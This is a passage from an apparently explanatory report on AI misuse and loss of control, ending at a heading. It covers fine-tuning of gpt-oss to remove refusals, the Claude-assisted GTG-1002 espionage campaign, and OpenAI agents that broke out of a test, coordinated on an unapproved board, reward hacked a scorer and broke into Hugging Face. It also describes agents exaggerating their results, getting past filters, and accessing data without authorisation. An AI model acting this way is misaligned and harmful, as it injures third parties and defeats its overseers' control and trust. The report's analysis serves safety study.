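A 50 percent success rate is also a low standard for many purposes. A company would not let an agent change its payroll unsupervised if half the changes failed. If mistakes were equally likely at every step, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would reach 80 percent reliability only on tasks of about five hours. An attacker may care less about reliability, since an attacker often loses little from a failed attempt and one success in ten may be enough.

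METR's tasks also have clear instructions and results that a program can usually check. RL works best on such tasks, so progress on them may overstate progress on work where success is harder to define. The time horizons do not show how much of the improvement came from larger models, RL or better scaffolds.

### What became of the 2020 claim

The history of agents bears out the 2020 commenter's second concern, that people would use GPT models as a starting point for more dangerous systems. GPT-4 could act only because somebody had connected it to tools and given it a task, and people chose the goals of both the ARC agent and ChaosGPT. Developers then kept working on models and made them into much more capable agents.

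Turning the model into an agent took less work than the commenter's distinction might suggest. According to the April 2023 post, people had built the first versions of programs like Auto-GPT in a few days. One participant in the discussion thought it had been wrong to take comfort in the idea that "GPT-N is not an agent", and predicted that everyone would see this within 18 months. Another thought Auto-GPT's failure was evidence that the whole approach might not work, though he said a later model could change this. The first participant was right about the direction, but the predicted date was probably too early, since GPT-4o still failed every replication trial in 2024.

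This history provides much less evidence about the calculator argument, because none of these tests looked for goals in a base model that nobody had asked to do anything. But RL adds a source of goals that a calculator does not have. A user may ask an agent to repair a program when training has taught it to make tests pass, and these goals can differ even though nobody intended them to.

In 2020, it was natural to imagine outsiders building dangerous systems from a model that its developer had sold or published. Outsiders built Auto-GPT from such a model. Today, the company that trains the text predictor usually trains the agent too, so a customer can receive a model that has already learned to act and may have learned shortcuts during that training.

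## gpt-oss: testing what an attacker could build from released weights

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two language models called gpt-oss, so anyone can run them and train them further. Before the release, OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible, to find out what an attacker might build from it.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, explain why testing the finished model was not enough. Developers of other open-weight models had reported how often their models refused unsafe requests, but an attacker with the weights can train the refusals away. On one set of questions about biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after further training by OpenAI it scored above OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

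The study covered biology and hacking. The biology part belongs mainly in the top left cell of the table, because a person would still have to do the laboratory work. The hacking part belongs in the top right cell.

### What a developer can no longer do

By releasing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI gave up the control over users that it had kept with GPT-3. Anthropic used this kind of control when it banned users who had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

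Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a developer cannot recall a model's weights once they are public. It can ask websites to stop offering the model, but people who already have copies can pass them on through file-sharing networks. The developer can also forbid some uses in the licence, though a criminal will ignore it. Cloud companies that host open models know which models their customers run, so they could do some of the monitoring for the developer, but nobody can monitor a copy on a private computer.

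The developer also loses control over what a copy contains. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an open model from Alibaba. A particular trigger caused the model to leak a software project's login credentials. Such an attack would harm someone who had downloaded the model for ordinary work.

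The test before release is therefore the developer's last chance to keep a dangerous model out of other people's hands.

### OpenAI plays the attacker

OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but could afford to train gpt-oss further.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss further with reinforcement learning, using the same software it uses for its own models. It first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its scores on general tests. It then trained one version on biology with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. OpenAI described the training only in outline and did not release the altered models.

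The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get out of the public version by tricking it. OpenAI also tested three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

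| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge, multiple choice | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | Too close to call |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
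| Four outside biology tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking exercises | Worse | Not compared |

The models were better at answering written questions than at working out why an experiment had gone wrong. For this study, OpenAI built a troubleshooting test from procedures that scientists with doctorates had carried out themselves and that could not be found online. The scientists wrote up the procedures and introduced mistakes for the models to diagnose. Both o3 and gpt-oss did worse than the experts, which matters because a novice in a laboratory would need help with troubleshooting.

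*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes, less reassuringly, that the best models, both open and closed, came within five percentage points of the estimated score for human experts on the test of practical knowledge.

The comparison with other open models probably makes gpt-oss look more exceptional than it was, because OpenAI did not give those models the same extra training. But OpenAI may have underestimated what gpt-oss could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their scaffolds were simple, and most of the tests used harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks. OpenAI did not test self-improvement, the third danger its rules cover, because it thought the model was far below the threshold.

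### Why the hacking training achieved so little

The hacking exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately weak program to find hidden text. Training on 264 easier challenges improved the model's score on the professional ones only slightly, within the margin of error. OpenAI also built five simulated computer networks that required a longer chain of steps. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed any of them without hints.

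Most of the gain in biology had come from removing refusals and using the browser. Neither helped with hacking, because the original model had never refused the hacking tests and the web rarely contained anything useful. The model mostly failed in the same ways as GPT-4's agents two years earlier. It wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, and gave up on promising approaches or guessed the answer. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as a general agent, so a little more practice at hacking did not fix these problems.

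An attacker can also retry after a failure. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws on their own computer, but would be risky for someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a company's network.

This result is already out of date as a guide to newer models. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and had written working attacks without human guidance. An attacker starting with open weights that capable would need fewer than 367 attempts at an exercise.

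### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to review its method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it adopted nine. One of them exposed a flaw that had inflated the models' scores on a test of their ability to find errors in procedures. OpenAI corrected the test and reran it on all the models.

METR's review was narrow. METR could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and OpenAI did not ask it whether to release the model. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI approved METR's account of the review before publication and had METR remove one reference to an unpublished draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

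METR also asked what score would have counted as "High". OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance, but it did not disclose them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but they have to trust OpenAI's claim that o3 was safely below the "High" thresholds.

### The marginal-risk method

Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. They argue that the danger was small because the altered model was generally less capable than o3 and added little to what attackers could already do with other open models.

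The second reason is an argument from marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues set out how to make such an argument properly, in six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
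6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

In one of their two worked examples, Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open models added little to the risk of attackers finding flaws in software, because attackers had long used automated tools for this and defenders could use the same tools to find the flaws first. In the other, they judged that open models added considerably to the risk of fake sexual images. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but open image models let someone with no skill make them of a particular person, and defences were poor.

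They applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete. The gpt-oss study has gaps too. It describes the attacker in detail and states its uncertainties openly, but it covers defences only briefly. If hospitals or laboratories became better at stopping an attack, the same test score would represent less danger.

Kapoor and colleagues do not claim that the method can settle whether to release a model. The method does not compare the risk with the benefits of openness, and it cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

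### When every release raises the baseline

As with the staged release of GPT-2, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. With open weights, the increases can come from different companies, so no single company has to approve the total increase. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario.

Suppose three developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe (an example adapted from the online discussion of *marginal risk is bs*). The chance that at least one of the first two causes a catastrophe is 96 percent, and the third raises this to 99.2 percent. Each developer can truthfully claim to add only 3.2 percentage points to the risk from the other two, even though a catastrophe is almost certain.

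*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to this kind of comparison especially for open models. An open model stays available even if it turns out to be dangerous, so it raises the baseline permanently, whereas a company can withdraw a dangerous closed model and bring the baseline back down.

The usual reply is that withholding a model achieves little if attackers can already download an equally good one. This argument is strong when the models are equivalent and the harm comes from a determined attacker. It is weaker for accidents, because another model can bring in more users, and GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* points out that harms such as bad health advice tend to grow with the number of users.

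A company can also keep the marginal comparison and add a fixed limit. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well, because a series of small steps could otherwise reach a dangerous level. Another option is to compare each model with the technology people had before modern AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about specifying which baseline they use. Either remedy would stop the baseline from shifting, but outsiders can enforce a fixed limit only if they know what it is, and OpenAI kept the details of the one it applied to gpt-oss private.

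### The next test: Inkling

Open-weight models improved quickly after gpt-oss. Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines released in July 2026, scored 41 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, while the larger gpt-oss model scored 24, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model* (2026). The index does not measure danger, but it shows that less than a year after gpt-oss, an attacker could download a much more capable model for free and build on it.

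Thinking Machines tested Inkling with its own evaluations, had four outside organisations examine it, and ran a fine-tuning study to estimate its worst-case capabilities. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether Inkling would make dangerous abilities easier to use, for example because it was so easy to customise. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company previewed a smaller version at the same time but held back the weights until it had finished testing.

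Inkling was no more dangerous than its rivals by these tests, but those rivals were better than the models gpt-oss was compared with. The total risk could therefore have grown even if the conclusion is correct.

At some point a model may be too dangerous to release without safeguards. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* found that Muse Spark, a closed model, probably reached the company's "high risk" category for chemistry and biology before Meta added protections. Meta then released the model with those protections, which it could not have relied on if it had published the weights.

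Wallace and colleagues hoped that researchers would find ways to stop people from training open models for harmful purposes. So far these methods have been unreliable. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* and found that the protection often failed when an attacker trained the model in a way its designers had not expected.

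### A hateful model made on purpose

Before gpt-oss, one person had already adapted an open model without a large budget. In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned the open language model GPT-J on 134.5 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, a forum known for hate speech and conspiracy theories. He called the result GPT-4chan and had it post on the same board.

The bots wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, including 15,000 in one 24-hour period, according to The Gradient. The Next Web reports that the board normally received about 150,000 posts a day, so the bots could have written roughly a tenth of that day's posts. Users eventually worked out from the number of posts that they were dealing with a bot.

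Kilcher also published the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face at first disabled the online demo but left the model available for download with a warning. The AI Incident Database records that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the model could help researchers study the effects of such training data. Hugging Face later blocked all access, but people had already downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*.

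Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University led a public condemnation by AI researchers. In the discussion on Hugging Face's *ykilcher/gpt-4chan* page, one person challenged a critic to name a concrete harm that GPT-4chan made possible and GPT-2 or GPT-J did not. This is a marginal-risk argument, and Liang later co-wrote the Kapoor paper that set out how to make one. The argument gives some support to publishing the model, since anyone with the same posts could have fine-tuned GPT-J, but it does not justify releasing the bots on people who had not agreed to take part.

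GPT-4chan belongs mainly in the top left cell of the table. Kilcher succeeded in making a model that wrote like the board's users. The bots posted automatically, but any harm came from what people read.

### A misaligned model made by accident

Fine-tuning can also change a model in unintended ways. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on code with security flaws made it misaligned on questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. A software company that fine-tuned an open model on its own old programs, without noticing how many flaws they contained, might test the model's code but never check its answers to questions about medicine or politics.

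Narrow training harms a model's answers to some questions more than others, so a few good answers are weak evidence that the model is safe. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) investigated why, and found that the original model's internal activity while processing a question could help predict how well aligned the answer would be after the narrow training. If this holds up, developers might be able to tell in advance which subjects to test most carefully.

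Zhang and colleagues also tried changing the learning schedule for one narrow task, to see whether the model could learn it without the side effect. They found no strong run that fitted the training examples equally well and behaved better on other questions. This result covers only one task, but it suggests that adjusting the schedule does not easily prevent the side effect.

The gpt-oss study tested how capable a skilled attacker could make the model. It was not designed to find emergent misalignment, which can arise from a customer's ordinary training and need not make the model more capable. METR also noted that if a biology start-up retrained gpt-oss for legitimate research and published the result, it might unintentionally give attackers a better starting point. OpenAI had left that possibility outside the scope of the review.

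## The 2025 espionage campaign run with Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its agent for writing and running code. It concluded that hackers backed by the Chinese government were using the agent to break into companies and government agencies. Most of what outsiders know about the campaign comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which calls the group GTG-1002.

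A month before the campaign's discovery, OpenAI reported that no version of gpt-oss could get through a simulated computer network without hints. GTG-1002 used a different model, with people checking its work, and got into real networks.

### What Claude did and what people did

The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Most attempts failed, but Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reports as many as four, or roughly one target in eight. None of the successful break-ins was against the American government. A few successes may still be a good result for a spy, since one well-chosen victim can justify 30 attempts.

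The operators built a program around Claude Code. When a person entered a target, the program divided the attack into small jobs for several copies of Claude. The copies surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected login details and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

People chose the targets, then approved the move from surveying a network to attacking it, approved the use of stolen login details to go further in, and decided which data to take. In a shorter summary published under the same title, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting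 a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes.

Anthropic attributes 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work to Claude. It based this figure on the speed, number and pattern of the requests, but did not publish the calculation. In the two examples, the operator's share of the time was about 3 to 5 percent, if the operator's shorter times are paired with Claude's shorter times and the longer with the longer. In the hearing transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, described the 80 to 90 percent figure as a share of the campaign's tasks.

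The figure also seems to leave out the work of building the scaffold. In an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called this the hardest part of the system and said it took a lot of human work. Claude's large share of the work also doesn't mean it had a large share of the control. It did not start attacking a target until a person had reviewed its survey, so the campaign would have stopped there without that review.

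Anthropic treated Claude's speed as proof that the model was working on its own. It first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second at the campaign's peak, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even the corrected rate is too fast for a person at a keyboard, but an ordinary script could match it. The speed is therefore evidence that the work was automated, but not of how much judgment the model contributed.

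### The model's false reports

Claude often exaggerated its results. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude sometimes reported getting into an internal system when it had not.

GPT-4 agents had made up results in the same way in 2023. In the 2025 campaign, human operators had to check everything Claude claimed, which slowed them down. The approvals were partly meant to catch these mistakes. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Better models would make fewer of them, so attackers could drop some of the checks.

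### The extortion case of August 2025

Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) had described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including hospitals and other healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude examined the victims' stolen financial records to work out how much each could pay, and wrote ransom notes that mentioned their budgets and the regulations they might have broken. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

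| | Extortion case | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | One criminal | A group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state |
| Aim | Ransom | Intelligence |
| Organisations | At least 17 possibly affected | About 30 targeted, as many as four breached |
| Cover story given to Claude | Authorised security testing | Authorised security testing |
| Human part, in Anthropic's November account | Directing the operation throughout | A few approvals per campaign |

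Anthropic called GTG-1002 an escalation because people had been "very much still in the loop" in the earlier case. Its August account of that case gives a different impression, describing Claude as making both tactical and strategic decisions, such as how to enter a network and which data to take. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Klein as saying at the time that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end".

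The two accounts are consistent if the criminal kept prompting Claude but let it make many of the choices, while GTG-1002's scaffold did the prompting and people made the main choices. In that case, the agent in the espionage campaign needed less attention but did not clearly have more discretion. Whether Anthropic is right that it found the first large cyberattack "without substantial human intervention" therefore depends on what counts as intervention. The more modest description in the headline of the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", fits the evidence better.

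### What security researchers objected to

Many security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to check its claims. Reports of this kind usually include indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses an attacker used or the digital fingerprints of its files, which other organisations can search for in their own systems. Anthropic's report had none, so defenders could not tell whether they had been victims too, according to the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. A month earlier, the security company Volexity had included indicators in its report on a different group of hackers that used language models, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

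Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others it had agreements with. This helps those partners, but everyone else still has to rely on the company's account of what happened. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but listed details missing from the disclosure, including how often people had to intervene and how reliable Claude's output was.

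Critics also complained that Anthropic had an interest in the story. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open models out of existence. He worked for a competitor, so he had an interest in the argument as well. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that some researchers suspected a marketing tactic. Reporting that a foreign government chose Claude for its spying does advertise Claude's abilities, but Anthropic also had to admit that the attackers had fooled its safeguards and that it took up to two weeks from their first confirmed attack to detect them.

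The British researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the attackers had used off-the-shelf techniques that defenders already knew how to detect. Anthropic largely agrees. Its report describes the tools as mostly standard and free, and Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack methods. He considered the amount of work one person could do to be new, and his preliminary estimate was that it equaled the work of a ten-person team.

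This is a claim about marginal risk, and its importance depends on the attacker. A government that already employs hundreds of hackers can find ten people for a campaign it cares about, so Claude mainly saved it labour. The criminal in the extortion case may have had no way to hire a team. If Graham's estimate is about right, Claude's ability to replace a team matters more when the criminal uses it, even though the spies attracted more attention.

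China's foreign ministry said Anthropic had made its accusations without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. Anthropic cited the group's infrastructure, its targets, and operators who kept Chinese office hours and holidays, but it withheld some of what it knew. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that state hackers would use an American company's model, where they were likely to be caught, when they could have used a private one. She speculated that they wanted to be seen. The attackers' nationality doesn't affect whether an agent carried out the attack.

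### Agents in the hands of more attackers

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared GTG-1002 with other attackers. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and classified each user's actions using a standard catalogue of techniques. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several users Anthropic considered low-risk used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out for its scaffold, which let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another.

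Most of the 832 did not do this. About 69 percent used Claude to develop tools, mainly malicious software, and only 6.5 percent used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The share that Anthropic rated as medium-risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also designed the risk score themselves, which measures how worrying a case is rather than whether the attack worked.

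By September 2026, Anthropic had found state hackers, criminals and political activists working the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from the previous eight months and includes indicators of compromise for several of them. In one case, a group with apparent links to Russian intelligence used agents to check whether security products had detected its malware, and to rebuild the malware if they had. In another, a group whose members included two Chinese undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. Affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters stole login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work.

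People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) describes them as overseers. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable and warns that they are not typical. They therefore show that many kinds of attacker can now work this way, but not how many do. The evidence still comes from Anthropic, which sells the model.

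According to Anthropic, free programs now reproduce much of what GTG-1002's scaffold did, so attackers no longer have to build everything themselves. If building the scaffold was the hardest part in 2025, the work that required skilled people is now much easier to skip.

### Refusing the customer or limiting the agent

GTG-1002 belongs in the top right cell of the table. It counts as misuse because the operators intended the harm, and as starting-point risk because an agent carried out most of the attack. The first hackers Klein saw in 2025 belong further left. In March they were copying text out of a chatbot to build malicious software and phishing messages, as most of the influence campaigns did for their posts. By September the attackers had connected the model to tools, so they no longer had to transfer its output to the target themselves.

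The natural remedy for misuse is to screen users and their requests. GTG-1002 got past this screening by posing as a legitimate security firm, splitting the attack into jobs that looked harmless separately, and spreading the jobs over many accounts. A filter that judges one request at a time will miss such an attack, because the intent is visible only when the requests are viewed together. Anthropic has since worked on detecting patterns across many steps. On its most capable models, it blocks some requests outright, such as those for ransomware. It also has a programme that verifies security professionals, who often need the same help as attackers.

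Screening users works only if the supplier knows who they are. In spring 2026, an activist attacked European political parties and news organisations for a month using stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a customer's paid account. The requests therefore appeared to Anthropic to come from legitimate customers. Screening also fails completely if attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, as Saade would have expected a state to do.

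If the problem is what the agent can do, the remedy is to limit its access and permissions. Companies commonly do this by requiring a person to approve risky actions. GTG-1002's agent had this safeguard, but the attackers themselves approved its actions. They also controlled the scaffold, so anyone else could take away the agent's tools only by cutting off its access to the model.

The organisations under attack could still limit what the agent reached. A stolen password is less useful if logging in also requires a code from an employee's phone, and an intruder on one computer can do less damage if the network keeps the customer database separate. Daniel Card, a security professional quoted by The Stack, complained that most organisations have not taken even these basic precautions. They work whichever model the attacker uses and whoever pays for it, and they would also hinder an agent that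 attacked without being told to.

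## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack and did not connect them with the break-in until a week after it had ended.

### From the test to the break-in

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 capture-the-flag exercises. In each one, an agent has to use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never intended to release carried out most of the attack. OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards than its public products have because it wanted to measure what the model could do.

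OpenAI meant most of the agents to work alone and without internet access. The agents left their test environment, and many traded messages on a board that OpenAI had not approved.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices such messages and some unapproved internet access |
| 4 July | Heavy activity by agents knocks out an internal OpenAI service |
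| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 to 20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. According to a lawsuit by the state of California, described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks repairing the damage.

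Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some early warnings and failed to act on others. According to the lawsuit, one warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged agents searching for security flaws. Staff thought this was part of the test, which was reasonable because the agents' job was to find security flaws. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the programmer Willison adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details and Hugging Face replied that it already had.

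METR's figures come from a six-day investigation at OpenAI by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI chose the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says the text discloses any removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read, and left much of the reading to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable.

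### Cheating on an impossible test

Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and some of those may have no solution. These 198 made up 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board during the incident. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat.

They found one within four hours, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by a member of the investigation. The agents could now work out the flag for any exercise, but they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scoring program would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool the scoring program, and that work led to the attack on Hugging Face.

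METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. It based this on the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, where learning about the scoring was the most common purpose. Some agents hoped to find solutions to their own exercises, and OpenAI gives that motive more weight in its account.

The break-in could not have raised the agents' scores. OpenAI's version of the scoring program never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had. They were reward hacking, but they were mistaken about how the reward worked. Someone looking only at the scores would not have noticed that the agents had spent days attacking another company.

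Earlier training may have encouraged the agents. OpenAI found that in one training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and scoring code, and training then reinforced this behaviour. Agents that were supposed to be isolated also messaged each other more often as a run of this kind went on.

Some agents recognised that they were doing something they should not. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another stopped for the same reason, then resumed after a different agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Others refused to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

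### An attack with no customer

The case belongs in the bottom right cell of the table, because no person intended the harm and agents carried it out. OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to break into the test programs, but not into another company. The go-ahead that one agent received does not move the case to the top row, because another agent sent it.

Anthropic could ban the customers behind the espionage campaign, but OpenAI had no customers to ban over the July break-in, because the research model had no users outside the company. By Greenblatt's estimate, roughly 5 percent of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, but those agents were also taking OpenAI's own test. Checking customers' plans, filtering their requests or keeping the weights private would have made no difference.

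The gpt-oss study treated testing before release as a way to prevent harm. ExploitGym had a similar purpose, since OpenAI used the results to decide what safeguards a model needed, but in this case running the test caused harm. In one respect, OpenAI's customers were better protected than its own researchers, because the company had not applied its usual safeguards to this test.

Those safeguards included programs that monitor a model's reasoning and alert staff to signs of trouble. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of what the early July monitors would have caught.

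### Other attacks that nobody ordered

OpenAI reviewed its records and found more cases. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

On 18 June, one agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened both public and private files. Australian authorities said it had not reached any individual's data. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found the case on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The agent had an ordinary research task, so this kind of access can happen even when nobody has asked an agent to hack.

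OpenAI did not disclose every case promptly. Its agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding site, but it said nothing about them until outside researchers published the evidence. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying it had considered the case similar to ones it had already shared. In October it disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover them until months after they happened.

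California alleges in a lawsuit filed on 16 November that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times, and that it had made only 27 of these cases public. No court has tested the allegations. An OpenAI spokesman replies in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

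Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July and September. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* describes them as tests in which the models had internet access by mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional business but reached a real one with a similar name, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real systems then installed. An early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information after trying and failing to abort. An internal model broke into unrelated accounts before stopping.

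These models did not have to escape, because people had left them a way out. Opus 4.7 may have mistaken a real company for its target, while some of OpenAI's agents had identified Hugging Face as outside their task. Better test procedures would probably prevent a mix-up over names, but they would do less to stop an agent that identifies a limit and ignores it.

Chinese models have behaved in similar ways. Researchers working with Alibaba's ROME agent reported in December 2025 that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission.

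The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. News of the break-in may have prompted people to report cases they would otherwise have ignored, so the small increase is weak evidence that agents were behaving worse.

OpenAI disclosed a stranger case on 18 November. After an agent's context (the text it was working from) was reset, the agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that this behaviour came from safety training meant to help its models resist prompt injection.

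### Two pauses and a shelved model

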